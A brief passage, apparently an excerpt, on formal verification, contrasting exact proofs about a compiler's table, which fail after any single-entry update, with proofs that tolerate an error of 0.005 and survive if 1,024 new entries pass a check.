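An exact proof also depends on details that may change without notice, such as the table that a compiler builds. If an update changes one entry by one code, the proof about the old table no longer applies, and the solver has to start again. A proof that allows an error of 0.005 still holds after the same update if the 1,024 new entries pass a check.
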